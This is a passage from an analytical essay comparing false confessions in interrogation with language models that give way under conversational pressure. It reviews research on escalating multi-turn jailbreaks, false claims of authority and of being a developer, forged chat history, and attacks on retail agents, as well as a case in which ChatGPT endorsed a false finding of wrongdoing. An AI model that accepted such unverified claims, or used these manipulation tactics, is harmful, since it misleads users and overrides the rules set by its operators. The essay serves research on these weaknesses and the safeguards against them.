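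The comparison controls for the number of exchanges better than for the amount of text. Refusals are usually short, so ten of them add much less to the context than ten full answers. The success rates also depend on a single automatic grader, GPT-4o, and on the scoring rule. A conversation counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. Stricter grading greatly lowered the measured success rate of a similar attack on GPT-5.

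A second experiment kept the number of preliminary questions the same and varied only their severity and order. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 50 final requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

| Model | Rising severity | Mild questions only | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
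| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that rising severity worked best on every model, but it only tied with another order on three of the seven. It beat mild questions by four requests on ChatGLM and by two on Qwen2. It was clearly ahead of both alternatives only on Llama-3.

The two Vicuna models provide the best evidence that the number of questions alone doesn't explain success. With the same number of questions, the questioning nearly always succeeded when severity rose or stayed mild, but it succeeded about one time in four in the third condition, perhaps because an early severe question prompted a refusal that influenced the rest of the conversation. The results don't show that rising severity is always necessary, since mild questions worked just as well on these models.

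All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between conditions is more useful, but researchers would need to repeat it on newer models and in conversations much longer than ten exchanges.

### Drift in supportive conversations

A model may also drift towards a bad answer when the user wants comfort rather than prohibited help. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated mental-health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients who talked to DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 exchanges. It also judged whether each reply crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing bad would happen, acting as the patient's doctor, or agreeing with a harmful belief.

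In one version, the patient followed a script that moved gradually from everyday worries to more difficult subjects. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the model seemed to be giving way. Both versions led to boundary violations at similar rates, most often when the model promised certainty or safety. But the first violation came after an average of 9.21 exchanges with the script and 4.64 with the adaptive patient.

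If conversation length mattered most, the two versions should have taken about equally long. The script also largely determined when a violation could happen. One patient, for example, was supposed to spend the first six exchanges talking about café shifts and trouble with a roommate. A model can hardly give a false assurance about self-harm before anyone has mentioned it, so the average of 9.21 partly reflects when the difficult subjects came up.

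The simulated patients were also trying to make the model fail, so this stress test doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations drift. Some real users apply similar pressure without meaning to. An anxious person may ask "but are you sure I'll be fine?" many times over an evening, and each time a careful answer will be less comforting than a promise.

Researchers could test whether the conversation itself caused a violation by giving the same model the patient's final message in a new conversation, along with a short, neutral summary of the facts. If the model made the same promise there, the earlier exchanges would not be the cause. Cheng and colleagues ended each conversation at the first violation, so their results also don't show whether a model would have corrected itself in the next reply.

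### Whether "fatigue" describes anything in a model

A language model has no equivalent of the exhaustion a suspect feels during a 16-hour interrogation, because only text carries over from one reply to the next. Similarly, a well-rested person can read the transcript of that interrogation and stay rested, because the suspect's exhaustion isn't in the text.

"Fatigue" could therefore only mean a decline that comes with length, regardless of what the text contains. So far there is little evidence of such a decline. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, repeating a request for up to ten exchanges barely helped. In the experiment that pressed claims on eight models, most of the lasting concessions came after the first push, whereas fatigue should have produced more of them later. But those conversations had only four exchanges, and people now use models in conversations that go on for days.

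A better test would be to insert different amounts of neutral text, from a few exchanges to thousands, before the same final question and check whether the answers got worse. If they did, the most likely cause would be that the model has trouble using very long texts, which developers could study without referring to tiredness.

The word "fatigue" also wrongly suggests that rest is the remedy. A night's sleep would help an exhausted suspect, but a pause doesn't help a model, because a user who resumes the conversation in the morning gives it the same text as the night before, including every mistake and concession.

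## False evidence, claimed authority and isolation

Sleep does little to protect an innocent suspect from false evidence. If the police tell him that a laboratory found his blood at the scene, he can reason carefully from that premise and still reach a wrong conclusion. The claim gives him a reason to doubt what he knows, and isolation keeps him from discovering that it is false.

### The ploy and the bluff

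The Jury Expert describes several kinds of false evidence ploy, in which an interrogator claims to have proof that does not exist. The interrogator may invent an eyewitness, a video or a scientific result such as a DNA match, or claim that the suspect's behavior shows guilt. In a survey of more than 630 American and Canadian detectives, 92% reported using such ploys.

In a bluff, the interrogator pretends to have evidence that someone will examine, such as a rape kit on its way to a laboratory, but does not claim that it implicates the suspect. In theory this should worry only the guilty, since an innocent person has nothing to fear from the result.

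### A crashed computer and a broken lamp

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) introduced the computer-crash experiment that other researchers later used to study minimization. Students typed letters on a keyboard until the computer crashed by design, and the experimenter then accused them of pressing a forbidden key. All were innocent, and all denied it at first. A second participant, who secretly worked for the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had seen nothing. Kassin and colleagues report that the false witness raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48% to 94%.

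Typing speed also mattered. When students had typed slowly and there was no witness, 35% signed, compared with 100% when they had typed fast and the witness accused them. Someone typing fast can't be sure what every finger did, so the witness seemed to know something the student did not.

Another team tried an accusation that left less room for doubt. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, the review by Catlin and colleagues, describes how that team accused 55 students of breaking a lamp and told some of them that a witness had seen it. Nobody confessed, whether or not they were told about a witness. As with language models, a false claim had more effect when it was hard to rule out. The models rarely accepted that water boils at 110°C but often gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve.

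But one small experiment can't show that obvious innocence protects people. Innocent suspects have confessed to murders they would surely remember committing, but only after interrogators spent hours undermining their trust in their memory.

### Doctored video

In the computer experiment, 65% of the students who typed fast and heard the false witness later told someone else that they had pressed the key. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) tested whether seeing false evidence makes people more likely to believe they did something they hadn't done than only hearing about it.

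The researchers filmed students playing a quiz for fake money. A green tick after a right answer meant the student should take money from the bank, and a red cross after a wrong one meant they should pay it back. The researchers then edited the film, replacing a tick with a cross so that the student seemed to take money after a wrong answer. A few hours later, they accused every student of doing this and said there was video of it, but showed the video to only half of them. The experimenter told students that they would lose their £6 payment if they signed a confession and would have to see the professor in charge if they refused.

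The researchers accused students of wrongly taking money once in the first experiment and three times in the second. Outside raters found the second accusation much less plausible. To measure belief, the researchers secretly recorded each student talking to a supposed fellow participant in a waiting room.

| | Told about the video | Shown the video |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongful taking: signed | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
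| One wrongful taking: fully believed it | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Three wrongful takings: signed | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Three wrongful takings: fully believed it | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Almost everyone signed, whether or not they saw the video. The video mainly affected whether people believed they had taken the money, and mainly when the accusation was implausible. One student said they did not remember taking the money but added that the video was "quite clear".

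Nash and Wade mentioned evidence to every student they accused, so the experiments don't show how many would have signed without it. They do show that two groups can sign equally often but differ greatly in belief. In the second experiment, where this happened, students who saw the video were more than five times as likely as the other group to be fully convinced.

### Why a bluff can work on the innocent

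Perillo and Kassin tested bluffs in three experiments. In the first, they repeated the computer crash experiment and told some students that a server had recorded every keystroke, but that nobody could check the recording until later. Of these students, 87% signed a confession, compared with 27% of those who faced neither a bluff nor false evidence. Of those who faced a false witness, 79% signed. Each group had only about 14 students, so the bluff and the false witness may have been equally effective.

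Another of the experiments used a version of the cheating set-up, which allowed the researchers to measure true confessions as well. When the experimenter claimed that a hidden camera had filmed the session, 8 of 16 innocent students confessed, compared with none of 14 without the bluff. Among guilty students, the bluff made little difference, because most of them confessed anyway. With it, the diagnosticity was:

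93% ÷ 50% = 1.86

Many innocent students explained that they had signed because the recording would clear them. They still believed they were innocent, and in that sense the bluff gave them an accurate belief about the evidence. But they wrongly thought a confession would no longer matter once the evidence contradicted it. Jeffrey Deskovic made the same mistake when he confessed to a murder in New York after police told him they would test DNA from the scene. The test excluded him, but a jury convicted him, and he spent about 16 years in prison.

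John E. Reid and Associates' *Research Review* calls the bluff research an example of the "dangers of generalizing laboratory research findings to real-life situations". The firm argues that no authority on interrogation recommends what the experimenters did. Losing credit for a psychology session is far less serious than facing a murder charge, but Deskovic's case shows that people can reason the same way when the stakes are high. A better reason for caution is a later experiment, which found no effect on confessions from telling students about camera footage that nobody had watched yet.

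### What the pooled results add

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, a meta-analysis, reports that false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.98 compared with direct questioning and by 4.47 compared with information-gathering. If 10 of 100 innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 25 would confess when the interrogator also used false evidence. If 10 of 100 would confess under information-gathering, about 33 would confess when the interrogator used false evidence. Kassin and colleagues report slightly lower ratios, 2.88 and 4.34, from an earlier version of the meta-analysis.

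The plausible range is 1.6 to 5.6 for the first estimate and 1.5 to 13.7 for the second. Only one study compared false evidence with information-gathering directly, and the direct and indirect comparisons in this part of the analysis did not agree well. Results also vary widely between studies. In one experiment, real police officers questioned 120 innocent men, focusing on evidence with some of the men, and none confessed.

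False evidence may not help much even with guilty people. It multiplied the odds of a true confession by 0.37 compared with information-gathering, so fewer guilty people confessed. Suppose information-gathering drew confessions from 60% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people. Under the two estimates, false evidence would draw confessions from about 36% and 33%, and diagnosticity would fall from 6 to about 1.1. The 1.1 is very rough because the estimates have wide ranges, but an interrogator who lies about evidence may get fewer true confessions as well as more false ones.

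One of the experiments suggests a possible reason. Guilty students who heard about an invented eyewitness were less likely to confess than those who heard about no evidence. A guilty person knows what happened, so they may recognize the lie and conclude that the interrogator has no better evidence.

### Isolation removes the means of checking

Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. After hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had regained consciousness in the hospital and named him as the attacker. Tankleff broke down and confessed. In fact, his father was in a coma and died soon afterwards. A phone call to the hospital would have exposed the lie, but Tankleff could not make one from the interrogation room. He was exonerated 18 years later.

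Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant in Israel, tried to check whether police might be lying to him about evidence. Detectives investigating a girl's murder told him they had found her blood on his toolbox and clothing, and he answered that this was impossible. That night he asked his cellmate, who was an undercover detective, whether police could make up evidence, and the cellmate assured him that they would not. Zadorov confessed and was convicted, but a court overturned the conviction years later.

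These cases show that isolation, besides causing stress, cuts a suspect off from people who could check whether a claim is true. A lawyer who asks to see the laboratory report may help even if the suspect finds no comfort in the lawyer's presence. The outsider must be independent of the police and have access to the facts. Zadorov's second opinion came from the people whose claim he was trying to check.

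A model in an ordinary chat is in a similar position whenever the user is its only source for a claim.

### Paul Heaton's conversation with ChatGPT

In April 2026, The Intercept reported on an informal experiment by Paul Heaton, a criminologist and the academic director of a criminal justice center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. Heaton accused ChatGPT of hacking into his email and texting his contacts, which according to The Intercept it could not do, and used tactics from the Reid technique to try to get it to confess.

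ChatGPT denied the accusation. Heaton then tried bargaining, telling it that things would go much better if it admitted what it had done, but it still insisted that the act was impossible. He then turned to false evidence. He found the name of a real OpenAI employee and claimed that this person had told him about an architectural flaw that let ChatGPT into his email. By Heaton's account, ChatGPT's replies indicated that the accusation was impossible but that it could not disprove his claims.

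Finally, Heaton offered to write a confession for ChatGPT to "sign", and revised it until ChatGPT would endorse the wording. The final statement attributes the main finding to an investigation by OpenAI. It says that "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" sent unauthorized texts that appeared to come from Heaton, and blames an architectural flaw. The statement then reads "I accept this conclusion", followed by an offer to answer the technical team's questions and help prevent the problem from recurring.

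ChatGPT therefore accepted a false finding from an investigation that never took place, which is a real failure. But its statement doesn't include an admission that it sent the texts. The statement refers to a system "associated with" the session, which may or may not be ChatGPT. It doesn't mention hacking or email, although the accusation began with both. It also doesn't describe any intent or memory of the act, or explain how it happened. The Intercept's summary, that ChatGPT agreed an investigation had shown it hacked Heaton's accounts, goes further than the statement.

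In police terms, this is closer to a first admission than to a full confession, and Heaton supplied the words. It also resembles the reasoning of suspects who accept false evidence. If OpenAI had investigated and found such a flaw, ChatGPT would have had little basis for disputing the result, since it can't observe everything that OpenAI's systems do. Its mistake was to treat Heaton's report of an investigation as the investigation itself. It could have said that it would take such a finding from OpenAI seriously, but had no way of knowing whether OpenAI had made one.

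There isn't enough evidence to call the statement an internalized confession, because nobody tested whether ChatGPT would use the false claim elsewhere or whether it would have endorsed a statement that the investigation had cleared it.

A single conversation can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or why. The Intercept doesn't say which version of ChatGPT Heaton used. The invented report came after the accusation and the failed bargaining, and before the negotiation over wording, so any of these could have contributed to the result. Kassin saw the result as a warning about human suspects, but even what it shows about ChatGPT depends on whether others can reproduce it.

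Researchers could repeat the conversation hundreds of times, with and without the invented report, and have the user ask the model for a statement in its own words. They should also include accusations that are true. Heaton's result could have come from a model that signs everything or from one that signs only when the evidence is good.

### Sources, users and people who say they are developers

Heaton made the threats himself, while the report supposedly came from someone at OpenAI. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that attributing a claim to an authority can strongly affect a model's answers. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was correct. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without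 it.

In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert and named the same wrong answer had less effect than the supposed source. Still, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites four recent studies in which a user's authoritative role or more certain tone could make models more sycophantic.

Kumar and Chopra also found that models process the authority of sources and the authority of users partly separately. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sources and another linked to users, and removed each in turn. On Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern lowered agreement with false claims from sources by 69.6 percentage points and from users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern lowered agreement with false claims from users by 41.6 points and from sources by 10.8. Training a model to resist users' false claims may therefore leave it nearly as likely as before to accept false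 claims from sources.

If a source really has verified an answer, a model should often trust it over its own memory. But in this experiment, the word "verified" was just part of the note, and anyone can write that word.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them, a claim of authority the models could not check. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to test the claim by questioning the user. Claude declined because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer, although the user had supplied no credentials.

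Like Zadorov's conversation with his cellmate, the test looked like a check but added no independent evidence. The consequences were limited. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status gave no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. But Llama, an older and much smaller model, also began to claim that it could see its own hidden settings, and some of its claims didn't match the computer it was running on. Because these were a handful of staged conversations, they show one way a model can fail but can't establish how often it happens.

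*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more practical version of the problem, faced by models that act on a user's behalf. A simulated customer tries to get a retail assistant to break an explicit company rule, using tactics that include claiming authority and saying that another agent has already approved the request. The assistant can look up company records, so it is less isolated than a chatbot that has only the user's word.

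Across six models, the rate at which attacks succeeded or disrupted the assistant's work rose by a further 17% when the customer had first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. Jordan's neutral opening exchange had the opposite effect on requests for opinions, so an innocent start doesn't affect every kind of request in the same way. The six-model failure rate includes conversations in which the assistant resisted the attack but then failed to complete a permitted alternative, so it overstates how often the assistant gave in. It also doesn't isolate the effect of claimed authority.

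### Forged history

A user can also lie about the conversation itself. Some questions in *OP-Bench* (2026) test whether a model plays along when the user casually refers to shared memories that never existed. In the experiment that pressed claims on eight models, one tactic was to falsely claim that the model had already agreed. In both cases the false history appears in the user's message, so the model can at least compare it with the conversation available to it.

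An altered record is harder to detect. Chat software stores the conversation between replies, and someone who can change the stored copy can insert a reply that the model never wrote, which the software will then present as the model's own. The same sentence can reach a model as a user's claim, a forged earlier reply or a genuine record. Labels in the context may separate the user's words from the model's, but a forged reply carries the same label as a real one.

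Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, cite a study of 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins did not protect the conversation history from changes, and forging it made attacks three to eight times as successful. In their own tests, Giovanny and colleagues used checks outside the model to detect changes to the stored history. Software can do this by saving a digital fingerprint of the text and comparing it with a new one when the text is loaded. The checks caught all 126 alterations on each model, with no false alarms.

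A suspect has no such protection when an interrogator says, hours later, that the suspect supplied a detail of the crime. A recording would settle the question, as the fingerprint does for a model's history.

But a fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the text, not that the text was true. Heaton's story about OpenAI would pass the check because he did write it in the conversation. Giovanny and colleagues also found that the checks missed false claims that an attacker had spread across several harmless-looking pieces.

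### A true accusation that sounds false

Some surprising claims about a model's own conduct are true, so a model that avoided Heaton's trap by rejecting all of them would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a man has connected a model to his email account. On Monday it misreads an instruction and sends a private message to everyone in his address book. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, he tells the model what it did. The model has no record of Monday, and his accusation sounds much like Heaton's. A model trained to deny such accusations would confidently deny what it had done.

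The model can take his report seriously without accepting it as true. Suppose this happens to 5 of 1,000 users and 4 of them report it. Another 10 users make the same report mistakenly, perhaps because someone else used their account. Then 4 of the 14 reports are true, or about 29%. Any one report is probably false, but checking the sent messages folder takes almost no effort, and ignoring a true report could let the problem continue.

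If the model can open that folder, it should check. If not, it can say that it can't see Monday's session, so it can't confirm or rule out what he describes. It can still help him disconnect the assistant, warn the people who received the message and report the problem to the company. These steps are sensible whether or not the assistant was at fault, and the model can take them without confessing.

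A claim deserves more scrutiny when accepting it would benefit the user and harm someone else. If a customer says that a manager has approved a refund to a new address, the assistant should look for the approval in the company's records. Refusing all such requests would prevent this harm, but Giovanny and colleagues found that blanket refusal spoiled between 33% and 100% of legitimate turns. Older defenses that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore pair each attack with a similar request that the rules allow, such as a refund to a gift card already on the customer's account. An assistant gets full credit only if it refuses the attack and completes the permitted request.

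## How far the comparison between suspects and models holds

An assistant that looks up a customer's story in the company's records is doing roughly what a defense lawyer does by asking to see the laboratory report. Similarities like this suggest that interrogation reform has something to offer people who build models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Certain interrogation tactics cause innocent people to confess.
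2. Similar patterns of conversation make language models give way.
3. A safeguard works by changing the procedure, and doesn't rely on human psychology.
4. So a safeguard that works for suspects may also work for models.

The conclusion is qualified with "may", so it can hold even if suspects and models give way for entirely different reasons. A second person counting a shop's till catches an error whether the first clerk was tired or stealing. But not every safeguard works regardless of the cause, so the argument depends heavily on step 3.

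### Students, suspects and stakes

Much of the evidence that tactics cause false confessions comes from experiments on students. *False Confessions*, a 2024 review by Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, argues that these experiments reveal little about murder investigations. A student accused of cheating faces an awkward meeting with a professor, while a suspect who confesses to murder may spend decades in prison. The experiments leave out the fear of prison, which gives an innocent suspect a strong reason to keep denying the crime. Of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues, 23 used students, and none involved a real suspect or a real crime.

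Welner and colleagues expect an innocent suspect who is told that an eyewitness saw him at the scene to conclude that the witness is mistaken or lying, and to keep denying the crime. If they are right, a ploy that works on students in experiments might not work on suspects at all, rather than just work less often.

They also cite research on people whom police had actually questioned. Hayley Cleary, one of Kassin's coauthors, and Ray Bull surveyed 249 inmates and found that neither the length nor the location of an interrogation was related to whether the suspect fully confessed. Suspects who had already intended to confess had about 32 times the odds of doing so as other suspects.

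The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counted all confessions, true or false. Suppose that 5 of every 100 suspects are innocent, and that a tactic raises the confession rate among innocent suspects from 2% to 20% without affecting the guilty. False confessions become ten times as common, but total confessions rise by less than 1 per 100 suspects. That is about two extra confessions in a sample of 249, too few for the survey to detect.

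Welner and colleagues make a better objection to the 125 cases collected by Drizin and Leo, which is that the collection includes false guilty pleas and counts time in custody as interrogation. If police held a suspect for six hours and then questioned him for one, that would count as seven hours of interrogation. This weakens the case against long questioning in particular.

High stakes don't stop every innocent suspect from confessing. The Intercept recounts that John Reid won acclaim for getting Darrel Parker to confess to raping and murdering his wife, and that Parker turned out to be innocent. Kassin and colleagues describe how police in Idaho gave Christopher Tapp five polygraph tests, with false feedback after each. He confessed to a murder he had not committed and spent 20 years in prison.

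Welner and colleagues accept that explicit promises of leniency, threats of violence and false claims about a failed polygraph have all contributed to false confessions. The last of these is hard to reconcile with their doubts about other false evidence. They explain that some suspects mistake a polygraph for absolute proof, but people presumably trust DNA at least as much, so lying about DNA should create a similar risk of false confession.

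The best reply to the objection about stakes combines proven cases, which involve real stakes but can't isolate the effect of one tactic, with experiments, which can isolate it but only at low stakes. In a meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, Henry Otgaar and coauthors found that false confessors were more suggestible than the comparison group by 0.33 standard deviations in experiments and 1.09 in field studies. The average false confessor was therefore more suggestible than about 63% of the comparison group in the laboratory and about 86% in the field. If artificial settings exaggerated this effect, the difference should have been smaller in the field.

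This answers the objection only in part, because the result concerns who confesses, and a tactic could still work differently. Field researchers also often can't confirm that a confession was false. *The American Psychology–Law Society scientific review paper on police-induced confessions (2.0)* (2025) reports that the society's eligible executive committee members unanimously approved Kassin and colleagues' review. Their approval is a sign of the review's standing among psychologists but adds no evidence about suspects.

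The claim that some tactics cause false confessions is well supported for false evidence and explicit promises but weaker for moral excuses. Nobody has shown in a controlled study that moral excuses make innocent people confess to serious crimes, though real cases suggest they might. Three boys in New York falsely confessed to the 1995 killing of a subway token clerk, and each claimed a minor part, such as the lookout. They may have thought a small role was safer to admit. Welner and colleagues would restrict research to cases in which nobody disputes the confessor's innocence. This would give cleaner data but leave out innocent suspects who faced the same tactics and did not confess. Researchers need that comparison to measure a tactic's effect.

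### Two studies that seem to disagree

Models give way in conversation, but the evidence conflicts on how much the user's tactics matter. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, bad arguments and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. Meincke and colleagues, however, found that persuasion made the model more likely to comply with drug requests, most of all when it had already granted an easier request.

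Yang and colleagues measured whether models accepted false answers, while Meincke and colleagues measured whether they complied with prohibited requests. A model can often reject a false answer by checking it, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment the difficulty of that check mattered far more than the user's tactic. A prohibited request may contain nothing false, so the model has to judge whether to help, and the user's apparent identity or purpose can affect that judgment. Only Meincke and colleagues tested the effect of an earlier concession, but this can't fully explain why the results differed, because the other six persuasion principles they tested also raised compliance.

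Yang and colleagues also tested tactics narrowly. The user pressed the answer in the same words in all 13 conditions, and each tactic was an extra passage placed before those words. The extra passages made little difference, but the wording of the push itself might still matter.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) suggests that how often a model gives way depends on the pressure script used. Two people each wrote six scripts, which the researchers compared with a standard script on three small open models. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often under the new scripts than under the standard one. On one model, individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard to 8 points above it. These figures come from only 23 to 37 questions per model, and larger models may be steadier. Even so, a developer who tests a single script could badly misjudge how easily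 a model gives way.

The second step of the argument holds for some patterns and not for others. There is good evidence for an earlier concession and for a false claim that the model can't check, but much less for sympathy and sheer length.

### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman" because they respond to persuasion much as people do, despite lacking human experience. The researchers don't claim to know why, but they think training is the most plausible cause. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favors and keep commitments. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may also teach models to give in to social pressure.

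If that were the main cause, techniques that work on people should work on most models, since developers train them on broadly similar text. The door-in-the-face technique provides a test. In the original field experiment, 50% of people agreed to a request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. Jordan found that the technique raised compliance on four of nine models, lowered it on three and made no clear difference on two. Anthropic developed all four models whose compliance rose and one of the three whose compliance fell.

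Jordan concludes that human techniques carry over to models "one model family at a time". This mixed result makes human psychology a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. It doesn't refute the parahuman explanation, because the technique can also backfire on people, for instance when the opening request is excessive.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined when the tendency to give way appears. They tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. Each version received a short moral story and a verdict the researchers had written as if it were the model's own. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often disagreement reversed the verdict than the neutral remark did.

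In most of the 30 histories, the tendency was present before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This fits the idea that models pick it up from text. The later training strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others, so human feedback doesn't always make models more pliable.

In one model, OLMo-3 7B, the extra reversals rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added data containing instructions. The model may have learned to give way from examples of following instructions rather than from ordinary human writing, although Huang and Cai caution that several features of training changed at the same time.

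A model may also produce a human-looking result because its training data described the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open models a version of Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several other participants give the same obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. About a third of people go along with the group. The models almost never did when the task looked routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B went along 83.3% of the time, stating the right answer in its replies before switching to the group's. The two Llama models still almost never conformed.

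Naming the experiment may simply have cued gpt-oss-120B to give the expected response. Either way, a researcher who tested only that model and always named the experiment would have reported a strong human-like bias that the model didn't show in a routine task.

### If ChatGPT can confess, can anyone?

After Paul Heaton got ChatGPT to endorse a false finding, Kassin asked The Intercept, "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" He reasons that if ChatGPT can be induced to confess falsely without stress, fatigue or lost sleep, then people, who are subject to all three, should be easier to induce.

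ChatGPT lacks some of the reasons people have to resist making a false confession, so the fact that it confessed without feeling fear doesn't show that people would confess easily. An innocent man can usually remember where he was on the night of the crime, and he knows that a confession could send him to prison. ChatGPT had no way to inspect everything that OpenAI's systems had done, and it faced no punishment for agreeing. It may also have confessed because the conversation resembled police interrogations in its training data that ended that way.

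Heaton's result suggests that a false report can lead to a false statement without any stress. Experiments on people are better evidence, since most of the students who signed confessions to crashing a computer were neither exhausted nor facing prison. People also differ in how well they resist. Kassin and colleagues report that in the first of these experiments, about half of the students refused to sign when no witness accused them.

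### Accurate answers that a model should withhold

Outside evidence can expose a false confession because the confession is untrue. But prohibited help from a model may be accurate, which makes it more dangerous. For example, a chemist might find no mistakes in a model's instructions for making a poison. The model's error was to provide them at all, and identifying that error requires a rule about what the model may provide.

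People have to choose such rules, and they can reasonably disagree. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a test of 60 models, the researchers decided which positions a model should keep, and they accept that giving in could be reasonable. When a user insisted on something false, most current models warned the user twice and then apologized for the warning. Readers will disagree about whether this is a failure or good manners.

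The timing of the check also matters, because a judge can exclude a confession months after the interrogation, but nobody can take back instructions that a user has already read.

### Users don't answer to a court

Courts can enforce the legal rules on police interrogation by refusing to admit a confession as evidence. An officer who knows this has less reason to use a forbidden tactic. Some reforms therefore rely on the psychology of the interrogator rather than that of the suspect.

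A user may be anonymous, and someone who loses one account can often open another, so a rule against lying to a model would deter few people who meant harm. The company running the model has to build the protection into its own software. It can limit what a lie achieves, for example by having an assistant hold a refund until an employee confirms it.

An interrogator also controls the room and suspects the person in it of a crime. Most users just want help and can leave at any time. A safeguard that treated every user as a hostile interrogator would make the product worse for most of them to protect against a small minority.

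### Copies, reruns and retraining

Developers can test whether a user's false claim caused a model to give in. They can remove the claim, run the rest of the conversation a hundred times, and count how often the model still gives in. Nobody can rerun a real interrogation to find out whether a suspect would have confessed if the police hadn't lied about DNA evidence.

Attackers can also practice beforehand. Heaton has suggested having an AI question itself repeatedly to produce as many confessions as possible, much as the chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. He suspects the AI would arrive at something like the Reid technique. A tactic that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, whereas an interrogator meets a different person each time.

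Retraining can fix a weakness or move it elsewhere. Huang and Cai compared models that different teams had developed from the same base model. In one of their stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the chance of a reversal rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

Tests of a closely related model are a poor substitute for tests of the model that people will use. For one large model, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which an earlier version gave way most, and 90% of these were also on the finished model's list. When they made the list from a different model with the same base, only 50% of the questions were also on the finished model's list.

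### Nothing to escape from

A suspect who makes a compliant confession is often trying to escape stress. Models have no known equivalent of that stress, so a model could in principle refuse the hundredth request as easily as the first, and rest and reassurance would not help it.

But a safeguard designed to relieve stress can still help a model for other reasons. Ending a long conversation gives an attacker fewer chances to try again, and starting a new one removes earlier mistakes from the context. An independent check could also give the model new information, as a lawyer can for a suspect.

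### What each difference leaves standing

Step 3 holds for some safeguards but not others. A safeguard is worth testing on models if it controls what the model can see, check or do, but evidence from interrogation rooms can't show that it will work for models.

| Difference | Safeguards that lose force | Safeguards left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited help may be accurate | Fact-checking, except where the user presses a false claim | Checking a reply against a written rule before the user receives it |
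| Users aren't officials bound by law | Rules that depend on the questioner's good behavior | Software limits, independent checks of claims, and confirmation before the model acts |
| Developers can copy, rerun and retrain a model | A single round of testing, or tests of a related model | Fresh-context review, reruns without the suspect claim, and new tests after retraining |
| A model has no stress to escape | Rest and reassurance | Limits that reduce repeated attempts or clear the context, and advisers who bring in new information |

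## Safeguards that bring in an outside view: recording, advisers and corroboration

### The Confait case and the 1984 Act

In April 1972, firefighters in south London found a lodger named Maxwell Confait strangled in a burning house. Two days later, after more fires nearby, police picked up Colin Lattimore, an 18-year-old with severe learning disabilities. They questioned him and two younger boys, Ronnie Leighton, 15, and Ahmet Salih, 14, without a parent or other independent adult present, although the rules of the time called for one where practicable. All three admitted starting the fire at the house, and Lattimore and Leighton also admitted the killing.

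The boys had alibis for the original estimate of the time of death. At the trial, the pathologist said Confait could have died later, and the jury convicted Leighton of murder, Lattimore of manslaughter and Salih of arson. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 1975. An official inquiry then found that police had almost stopped investigating once they had the confessions, but still concluded that two of the boys were probably guilty. The Attorney General did not declare all three innocent until 1980, after new evidence that Confait had died about two days before the fire.

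The case led, through a royal commission, to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which governs police questioning in England and Wales. Under the Act and its codes, police must record interviews, let suspects rest, and bring in an independent "appropriate adult" for young or vulnerable suspects. A recording would have let the jury hear how the boys came to confess. An adult who knew Lattimore could have told the officers that he couldn't read or write. Anyone who compared the confessions with the medical evidence before accepting them would have noticed the problem with the time of death.

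### What recording changes

Interrogators behave differently when they know they are being recorded. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 61 police investigators examined a staged crime scene and interrogated a man who either had or had not committed the mock crime. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the investigators about the camera. The investigators who knew about it used less minimization, and their suspects thought these investigators were trying less hard to get a confession.

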